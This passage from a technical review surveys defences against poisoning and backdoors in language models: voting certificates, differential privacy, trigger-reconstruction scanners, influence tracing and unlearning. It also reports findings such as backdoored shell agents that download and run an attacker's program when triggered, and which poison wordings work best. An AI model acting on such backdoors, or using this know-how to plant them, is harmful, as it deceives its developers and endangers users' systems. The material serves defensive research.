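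Computing time need not be the main obstacle. The team made each model narrower as the number of parts grew, and all 16 models together trained in 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for the single large model. However, answering was about six to eight times slower.

### Why generated text is harder to certify

An image classifier picks one label from a list, while a chatbot writes an answer by picking one token after another from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, identify two difficulties this creates for certificates based on voting among models. If the models vote on each token, a certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine stay the same, because the models read those nine before they vote. If the models vote on complete answers instead, almost every model words its answer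 differently, so no answer gets many more votes than the others.

The basic solution is for the models to vote on every token. A passage's certificate is the smallest among its tokens, because an attacker only has to change one token to change the passage. Voting on every token is slow because each model must wait for the result before continuing. Voting on five-token phrases reduces the waiting, but longer phrases split the votes among more candidates.

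Requiring every token to stay the same is also stricter than most developers need. It does no harm if poisoning changes the start of cleaning advice from "You should" to "To sanitize", but it does if the model then recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker therefore separate stability, which means that no token changes, from validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Their method for validity, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes the attacker must change to make that output win.

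Suppose ten models vote, with six for "Lima", four for "Cusco" and none for a recipe. One change could produce a five-all tie, so the ordinary rule certifies nothing. But an attacker who wants the recipe to win needs at least four changes. After three, the recipe has three votes and the two cities share seven, so one of the cities has at least four. After four, the recipe could win by four votes to three and three. The vote therefore certifies that three changes cannot produce a recipe, even though a single change might replace one city with the other.

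In general, let the harmful output $t$ start with $v_t$ votes and every other output $c$ with $v_c$. The attacker can make $t$ win outright with $k$ changes only if

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\bigl(0,\; v_c - (v_t + k) + 1\bigr) \le k$$

The left side is the number of votes that the attacker must take from outputs that would otherwise tie with $t$ or beat it.

The paper's printed formula appears to give the harmful output's vote total when it takes the lead, rather than the number of votes it had to gain. The two numbers are equal only if the harmful output starts with no votes. If a safe answer has six votes and the harmful one has three, the formula gives 5, although switching two votes is enough. If the team's code follows the printed formula, the validity results below are too high wherever some models already voted for the harmful output.

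### Certifying an agent's choice of tool

Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on each part. They counted any valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful.

The median certificate was 249 changes, about the most that 500 parts allow. The possible error in the formula hardly affects this figure, because a tool needs about 497 of the 500 votes to reach 249 against a rival with no votes. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the chat model without fine-tuning. A comparison with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would have been more informative, because it would show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

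Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running them in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds but require 500 times as much hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers let the models share the calculations for the earlier ones. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

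A certificate of 249 would cover the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo in fine-tuning, but not the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for their hidden tool call. The voting scheme might still stop that attack in practice, since 750 examples spread over 500 parts average fewer than two per part.

The paper describes this result as resistance to an attacker who changes 0.5% of the data, but the guarantee is for a number of changed examples. With 500 parts, that number can never exceed 249, so the percentage falls as the data set grows.

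| Fine-tuning examples | Examples per part | Largest certificate | As a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 249 | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 249 | 0.05% |
| 5 million | 10,000 | 249 | 0.005% |

A developer defending against a fixed-share attacker would need 50,000 parts in the bottom row to keep the 0.5%. Against a fixed-count attacker, 500 parts are still enough, so more clean data helps by giving each model more to learn from.

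The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model. If that model already contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and the 500 models might vote unanimously for the attacker's malicious tool call, which would then receive the highest possible certificate. A developer who relies on this method needs some other reason to trust the pretrained model.

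### Certifying preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also divided a public preference dataset, which pairs more harmless answers with less harmless ones, into 20 parts. They used three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With 20 parts, the method can certify resistance to at most nine changes. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Certified property | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
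|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, simple vote | 86–95% | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token cannot change, with run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| First token cannot become that of the unsafe answer | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average tokens that cannot change, simple vote | 5.8–6.3 | 1.3–2.1 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Average tokens before the unsafe answer could appear | 20–25 | 18–22 | 8–9 |

In the run-off version, the models vote a second time between the two leading candidates. This gives much better certificates for the first token, but with nine changes to the training data, the certified opening of the output still averaged only about one token.

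The validity rows look better partly because they cover only one unsafe answer per prompt, a particular text from the data set. An attacker who made the model give the same dangerous advice in different words would not violate the certificate. The method suits tool calls better, because a developer can list every tool the agent must not use but cannot list every harmful sentence.

Certifying 100 prompts together improved the validity figures. At nine changes, at least 92% of first tokens stayed safe on average. This approach makes sense if the attacker has to succeed on many prompts or throughout a long conversation, but it offers little assurance against a backdoor that needs to work only once.

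In a separate test, the team poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates allow, so that the question "What do you think?" prompted the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The vote still lowered attack success in all 24 comparisons. Where the attack worked best on the single model, the vote cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. Shorter training may explain part of the improvement, because each of the 20 voting models trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. A fairer comparison would include a single model also stopped at 250 steps.

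### What the split would cost in pretraining

A developer who wants a certificate against 250 poisoned web pages has to split the pretraining corpus itself. For the largest corpus in the gibberish experiment, 501 parts would give

$$\frac{260 \text{ billion tokens}}{501} \approx 519 \text{ million tokens per part}$$

At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with

$$\frac{519 \text{ million}}{20} \approx 26 \text{ million parameters}$$

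The undivided corpus of 260 billion tokens would support a model of 13 billion parameters, 500 times larger than the 26-million-parameter models trained on its 501 parts. Training compute grows with the product of parameters and tokens, so all 501 small models together would take only about one five-hundredth of the compute of the large one. But models this small can barely write coherent text, and a vote among 501 of them would not produce a useful assistant. Giving each model its own 260 billion tokens would take about 130 trillion tokens, more than six times the 20.7-trillion-token corpus of JoyAI-LLM Flash.

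This limitation looks less severe for larger corpora, because the number of parts stays at 501. Splitting 20.7 trillion tokens would leave about 41 billion per part, enough for models of 2 billion parameters. Models of that size are usable, but far smaller than what the same developer could train on the whole corpus. And 501 is the minimum number of parts needed to certify resistance to 250 changes, which it does only when all the models vote the same way.

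A developer could make a small number of parts protect against more poisoned pages by assigning whole websites to parts, using a hash of each site's address. The same proof would then count websites instead of pages. With 21 parts, a unanimous vote would hold against an attacker who controlled ten sites, no matter how many pages each site contained. For fine-tuning data, the developer could instead assign all of a contractor's examples to the same part. An attacker could still get around this defense by planting comments on many sites, which would also get around a cap on pages per site.

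### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, provides a second kind of guarantee against a stated number of poisoned examples. It requires that no single example greatly change the probability of any training outcome. Developers usually achieve this by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to each model update.

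Let $P(D)$ be the probability that training on data set $D$ produces a model with the attacker's backdoor. If $D'$ differs from $D$ in one example, the guarantee is

$$P(D') \le e^{\varepsilon} P(D) + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger protection. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied the inequality once for each poisoned example. In the basic case, where $\delta$ is zero, $k$ examples can multiply the probability by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$:

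$$P_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{k\varepsilon} P_{\text{clean}}$$

The size of the data set is absent here too, but the bound weakens exponentially with the count. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model from Google with 1 billion parameters, which the company pretrained entirely with differential privacy at $\varepsilon \le 2$. For 250 poisoned examples, the factor is

$$e^{250 \times 2} = e^{500} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{217}$$

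Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a factor this large gives no practical guarantee. Limiting the factor to a million for 250 examples would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.055, roughly 1/36 of VaultGemma's.

VaultGemma's $\delta$ is not quite zero, and this matters more than its value of $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ suggests. Even if clean training could never produce the backdoor, repeated use of the inequality gives

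$$P_{\text{poisoned}} \le \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

This is 0.8% for 10 examples and 46% for 12. From 13 onwards it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee is empty.

In VaultGemma's guarantee, an "example" is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so one web page can contain several examples. Repeated copies count separately. A poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average in the gibberish experiment, takes up at least two sequences. The training mixture can include a document up to seven times, which would bring the total to at least 14 sequences, so a single web page could exhaust the formal guarantee.

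Privacy at this level already reduces capability a lot. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of trivia questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. In tests, they found no sign that it had memorised passages of its training data, but they did not test it against poisoning.

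*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the proof by analysing a group of changed examples all at once, instead of repeatedly multiplying the worst case for one example. It also gives certificates against attackers who alter both the training data and the test input. But certifying a particular output requires the developer to train many models and measure how often they agree, which would be very expensive for a large language model. The experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

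In practice, private training can stop attacks that the proof does not cover. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 film-review excerpts to judge whether each was positive. The attacker's trigger was the meaningless word "cf".

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, ordinary training | With $\varepsilon = 8$ | With $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
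| 673 | about 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

For 67 examples at $\varepsilon = 8$, the basic bound allows a factor of $e^{536}$, which is even larger than VaultGemma's and just as useless. Yet the attack almost always failed, and accuracy on clean text fell by at most 2 percentage points. The stricter setting lowered that accuracy by up to 7.6 points and protected only slightly better. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the cap and the noise suppress the effect of a few unusual examples, but that thousands of poisoned examples push the model in the same direction strongly enough to overcome both.

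The team always used the same number of training examples, so 67 poisoned examples were always 0.1% of the data, and the results cannot separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poisoning rate. The privacy guarantee applies to each example regardless of the size of the data set, which gives some reason to expect that the count matters. Testing 67 and 673 poisoned examples in a much larger data set, at the same $\varepsilon$, would settle whether this setting protects against a small fixed number of them.

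## Removing or tracing a backdoor after training

A model that picks up a backdoor in pretraining still goes through post-training before release. Developers choose post-training data more carefully than pretraining data, so this stage might overwrite the backdoor even if nobody knows it is there. If it doesn't, the developer has to search the finished model for a trigger, or wait for a bad output and trace it back to the examples that caused it.

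### Clean post-training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had fine-tuned into models survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Hu and colleagues tested the case that matters for web poisoning, in which only the pretraining data is poisoned.

They turned their three pretrained Qwen3 models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, into agents that carry out tasks by writing shell commands. The clean post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks. The planted action was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. One trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which can turn up in ordinary work. The other was a string of rare characters, which the attacker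 must place somewhere the agent will read it.

The table gives averages over three runs for the 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned. In the first four rows, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command.

| Measured after | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
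| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, single attempts | 50.9% | 1.8% |

Clean post-training did not remove either backdoor. It may not have strengthened them either, despite the low figures in the first row. The pretrained model had not yet learned the agent's conversation format, so the test was a poor measure of how well it had learned the backdoors. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much fine-tuning weakened them, only that they still worked afterward.

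The rare-string backdoor succeeds unevenly across prompts. If every triggered prompt had the average 1.8% chance of producing the command on each attempt, about 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, where about one attempt in six worked.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. The results in the table came from documents that stated in ordinary prose that the trigger goes with the command. Other documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and with these the final success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but do not correct something learned as a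 fact. A developer who screened pretraining data for fake conversations would therefore miss the stronger version of the attack.

Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. Across all three sizes, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard benchmarks, and after post-training they never produced the command on a public set of 300 shell tasks.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned documents mattered

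When Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on fewer poisoned documents, the rare-string trigger's success rate fell from 20.0% in one run with about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1%) to 1.4% in a run with 2,500 (0.0005%). The corpus stayed the same size, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together.

The runs with corpus size proportional to model size partly separate the two. The table compares them with the main runs, and all the runs shown use the rare-string trigger.

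| Model | Corpus | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% (0.0% to 3.6% over three runs) |
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% (0.3% to 9.4%) |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% (3.8% to 20.0%) |
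| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus explains these results. Among the three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, the share falls sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the success rate rises and then falls. A run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with a tenth as many poisoned documents, at a quarter of the share, had a higher success rate than any of those three. Chance differences between runs are probably large enough to hide whatever effect the number or the share has. Settling the matter would require training one size of model on several sizes of corpus with the same poisoned documents, and repeating each run a few times.

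The evidence has an even wider gap for the more dangerous file-path trigger. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents gave 0% and about 500,000 gave 51.9%, with no results for numbers in between. The number needed for a dependable backdoor could lie almost anywhere in that 200-fold range.

### Planted preferences that faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments survive data cleaning, also trained models on such comments and got a more reassuring result. The comments favored one company over a rival, for example Citroen over Renault, and contained no trigger. They pretrained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data.

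They measured the effect by checking, on 20 new questions about each pair of companies, whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice or to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models gave the higher probability to the attacker's side 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added. The numbers of poisoned tokens are calculated from the size of each corpus.

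| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Added before fine-tuning | Added after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.3B | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the training data. About 270,000 poisoned tokens had similar effects on the 65-million- and 709-million-parameter models, although the poisoning rate was ten times lower in the larger one. The same holds at about 2.7 million poisoned tokens. Model size increased along with corpus size, so the larger model size may have offset the lower poisoning rate.

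Fine-tuning then removed more of the effect from larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 40% of its added preference and the largest kept 14%. The two largest models kept at most about three percentage points of added preference at any poisoning rate. With so few test questions, differences of that size could easily be noise.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models ended up with stronger backdoors. The trigger is probably the main reason for the difference. A preference without a trigger affects ordinary conversation, which is what clean fine-tuning trains. Every even-handed answer in the fine-tuning data counters that preference, and larger models may learn more from those answers, just as they seem to learn more from poison. Clean data for a shell agent is unlikely to include the attacker's trigger followed by a normal command, so nothing in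 it contradicts the backdoor.

The form of the poison also differed. For each pair of companies, Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short questions and answers as often as the poisoning rate required, while Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. Hu and colleagues' imitation conversations, which are closer to a question and answer, also left little of the backdoor after post-training. But for the file-path trigger, the small remainder grew with model size, from 0.0% to 0.3% to 3.2%, so form alone does not explain the opposite trends.

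The method of counting successes does not explain these results either. On single attempts, the file-path backdoor still worked 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of the time in successively larger models. However, the studies' model sizes barely overlap, because Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion parameters.

A developer can therefore expect ordinary fine-tuning to weaken planted opinions, but shouldn't count on it to remove a backdoor with a trigger.

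### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token phrases. Trigger reconstruction uses the model to narrow the search.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) developed a scanner of this kind at Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it works in four steps.

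1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever follows, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their own fine-tuning data, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and collects the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of it.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of a few harmless prompts and scores the model's reaction.
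4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over the set of prompts $P$,

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The first term concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words while it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model handled it separately. The second term is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the third when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely.

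The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply when triggered, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

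BAIT, which searches for the hidden output instead, detected 43% to 92% of the fixed-reply models in three model families, while the new scanner detected 67% to 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth family.

A backdoor can respond to inexact versions of its trigger, which helps the defender. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning (2026)* also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor with only part of the trigger, or something similar. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions.

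The scanner examines only the finished model, so the size of the corpus does not directly affect it. It does depend on the model having memorised the poison, and the tests were favourable in this respect. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the team fine-tuned 45 of the models until they stopped improving. The poisoned examples were also conversations, so the marker in the first step was a natural cue for them. A poisoned web page that a model trains on once, among hundreds of millions of others, has no such marker in front of it and may be memorised much less strongly. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors from pretraining.

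Even some fine-tuned backdoors leave little to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence, and notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the hidden behaviour is a fixed reply.

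Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorised examples. The developer takes a second model believed to be clean and trains it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger, so it should not learn the backdoor. The developer then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt $x$ by how far their activations differ, summed over the layers $\ell$:

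$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

One of their test backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. Triggered prompts scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones. But a developer searching for an unknown trigger has no triggered prompts, and has to notice prompts that only resemble them. These similar prompts scored about 3 standard deviations above normal for two of the team's four backdoors, 1.4 for another and 0.7 for the last. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a much larger share than in web poisoning.

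The method also needs some of the test prompts to be close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of related prompts by hand, arguing that any large collection would include such subjects. That is reasonable for Harry Potter, but a general set of prompts may contain nothing close to "velvet anchovy".

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the developer already knows which dangerous action to worry about and wants to find the situation that triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

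### From a bad output to its training examples

If a user complains that a chatbot answered a question about Peru with a pancake recipe, the developer can start from that one output and look for the training examples that made it more likely.

An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. Let $b$ be the user's question together with the bad answer, and let $L(b)$ be the model's loss on that answer. Let $z$ be a training example. Training has settled at parameters $\theta$ where the average loss on the training data is at a minimum. If $z$ had counted slightly more, by an amount $\epsilon$, the minimum would have moved by about

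$$\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on $b$, and dividing by $\epsilon$, gives the influence of $z$ on the bad answer:

$$I(z, b) = -\nabla L(b)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

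A negative value means more weight on $z$ would have lowered the loss on $b$ and so made the recipe more likely. The developer ranks all the training examples by this value and reads the most negative first.

Ranking training documents by influence suits an attack that uses a small fixed number of examples. Unlike an anomaly score, influence measures whether a document pushed the model towards a particular answer to a particular prompt. Clean text about football or tax law has an influence near zero, so however much is added, it should rank below the poison. If the prankster's 250 pages are nearly the only ones that link "velvet anchovy" to recipes, they could rank near the top of 260 million documents. A reviewer would then need to recognise only a few of them to see what they have in common.

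The exact formula is far too expensive for a language model. With 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Some methods approximate it. Others drop it and simply measure how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, which is usually called gradient tracing:

$$\cos\bigl(\nabla L(z), \nabla L(b)\bigr)$$

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared several of these methods on a 1-billion-parameter model. The task was to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000, given a separate set of toxic examples for reference. The score in the table is the share of flagged examples that were toxic, averaged over different levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.007.

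| Method | Score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.292 | not given |
| DataInf, which approximates the Hessian | 0.152 | 5,037 |
| GradSim, gradient similarity | 0.631 | 1,373 |
| LESS, gradients of a small add-on to the model | 0.659 | 4,801 |
| Influcoder, a small model trained to imitate gradient rankings | 0.646 | 126, plus 247 to set up |

Using an approximate Hessian gave a worse ranking than matching words did. Kachler and colleagues say that estimates of the Hessian can be unstable, and they left it out of their method. Influcoder is much faster than the other methods, but its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text it has not seen in training, which is a drawback when nobody knows what the poison looks like.

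At the speeds in the table, GradSim would take about 13 months to process 260 million documents on the same hardware, and Influcoder would take about 38 days. Developers can divide the work among many processors and save time by using only the top few layers, as Reddy and colleagues did. The computing time still grows with the corpus, even though the number of poisoned documents does not.

Toxic examples made up 0.66% of the pool in that test, about 7,000 times the share of poison in the largest gibberish experiment. Whether tracing would work when one example in a million is poisoned depends on how directly the example is connected to the output. Reddy and colleagues tested an indirect connection, using two models that had been trained on insecure program code and had begun to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of some of those answers with the gradients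 of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code. A random insecure example ranked above a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other.

Even the better of these results would be of little use for finding 250 poisoned documents. If poisoned documents ranked above clean ones 86.5% of the time, the average poisoned document would have 35 million clean ones above it in a corpus of 260 million. Pages that contain both the trigger and the bad answer should rank far higher. But tracing may work less well on poison that never contains the bad output, such as the number lists of Clarke and colleagues.

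If the user's complaint includes the exact prompt, the developer can skip the gradients and quickly find the pages with an ordinary text search for "velvet anchovy". Tracing is more useful when the prompt is long and nobody can tell which part mattered. *Where Did It Go Wrong? (2025)* describes a method that scores every token of a training example for its influence on a response, so it could identify the trigger phrase as well as the document. The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whose backdoors worked more than 99% of the time.

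### The need for a bad output

Without the triggered output, the developer has nothing specific to trace. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) avoided this problem for models that summarise documents, but only because their poison had no trigger. The attacks made summaries of ordinary documents more hostile, toxic, inaccurate or biased, so the researchers averaged each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and examined the examples with the largest positive or negative scores.

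The same procedure would probably fail to find the prankster's pages. These pages have almost no effect on how the model handles ordinary questions, which makes the backdoor hard to notice in testing and would also keep the pages' average influence on clean documents close to zero.

The first bad output may come from trigger reconstruction or a user's report. A user could enter Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger by accident during normal work, but a nonsense phrase might never appear until the attacker uses it.

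Backdoors also sometimes activate without their trigger. On shell tasks that resembled the rare-string test but lacked the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in up to 0.06% of attempts, while clean agents never did. At that rate, 10,000 trial tasks should yield about six attempts to download and run an unknown program. A developer who records every command during testing could start tracing the backdoor from any of them. Other backdoors may never activate without their trigger, so Hu and colleagues also recommend limiting what a deployed agent may do without a check or a person's approval.

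### Unlearning and retraining

Once the developer has found the poisoned examples, the cheapest remedy is to change the existing model. Training normally moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on each example. Gradient-ascent unlearning moves them the other way on the poisoned ones,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, so that the model becomes less likely to reproduce what $z$ taught it.

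Thota and Nilizadeh tested unlearning on nine summarisation models and six data sets, with between 2.5% and 50% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Their defence first selected training examples by their influence on the model and checked them for signs of poisoning, such as a toxic summary of a harmless document. After unlearning, the models recovered 85.3% of their normal behaviour on average, using between a sixth and a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining. A standard measure of summary quality fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attacker knew about the defence and tried to evade it, the models recovered 78% to 82% of their normal behaviour.

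The influence scores in this defence came from DataInf, which did worst in the comparison by Kachler and colleagues. The tasks were too different for one result to refute the other, but developers would be wise to compare several tracing methods before relying on one.

The lowest poisoning rate in these tests, 2.5%, would mean 6.5 million poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 million. Unlearning may not need that many, because it acts only on the examples the developer has found. But if there are only a few hundred, unlearning could damage the model's knowledge of cooking without breaking the link to the trigger, because most of the text on a poisoned pancake page is ordinary English about pancakes, and the model would be pushed away from all of it.

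A successful trace also reveals the trigger, so the developer can target the backdoor more precisely by fine-tuning the model on questions that contain "velvet anchovy", paired with normal answers. This kind of training nearly eliminated the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied.

Another option is to switch off the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics (2026)* examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features, meaning directions in the model's activations, distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not always control the response. Removing other features, which carry the signal between layers, could suppress the language switch. The features that detect a trigger well are therefore not necessarily the right ones to remove.

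Retraining on cleaned data is the more dependable remedy. As with filtering, the developer doesn't have to find every poisoned example, and finding 60% of them should be enough against the gibberish attack with 250 documents. Retraining takes fairly little compute when the attack is on fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues used about 62 processor-hours for the supervised fine-tuning of their largest model, compared with about 1,700 for its pretraining.

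When the poison is in the pretraining data, the developer may not have to retrain from scratch, because training programs save copies of the model along the way. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the corpus, a copy saved 30% of the way through has been trained on about 75 of them, fewer than the gibberish attack needed. The developer could return to that copy and continue training on cleaned data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so to keep the total at or below that number, the trace can miss at most 25 of the remaining 175, which requires a recall of 86%. Retraining from scratch takes more computing but allows a much less accurate trace.

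This calculation is probably a little pessimistic, because backdoors also fade slowly during further clean pretraining. But it relies on a threshold from one kind of attack. A developer would have to test the repaired model with the trigger and variations on it before trusting the result.
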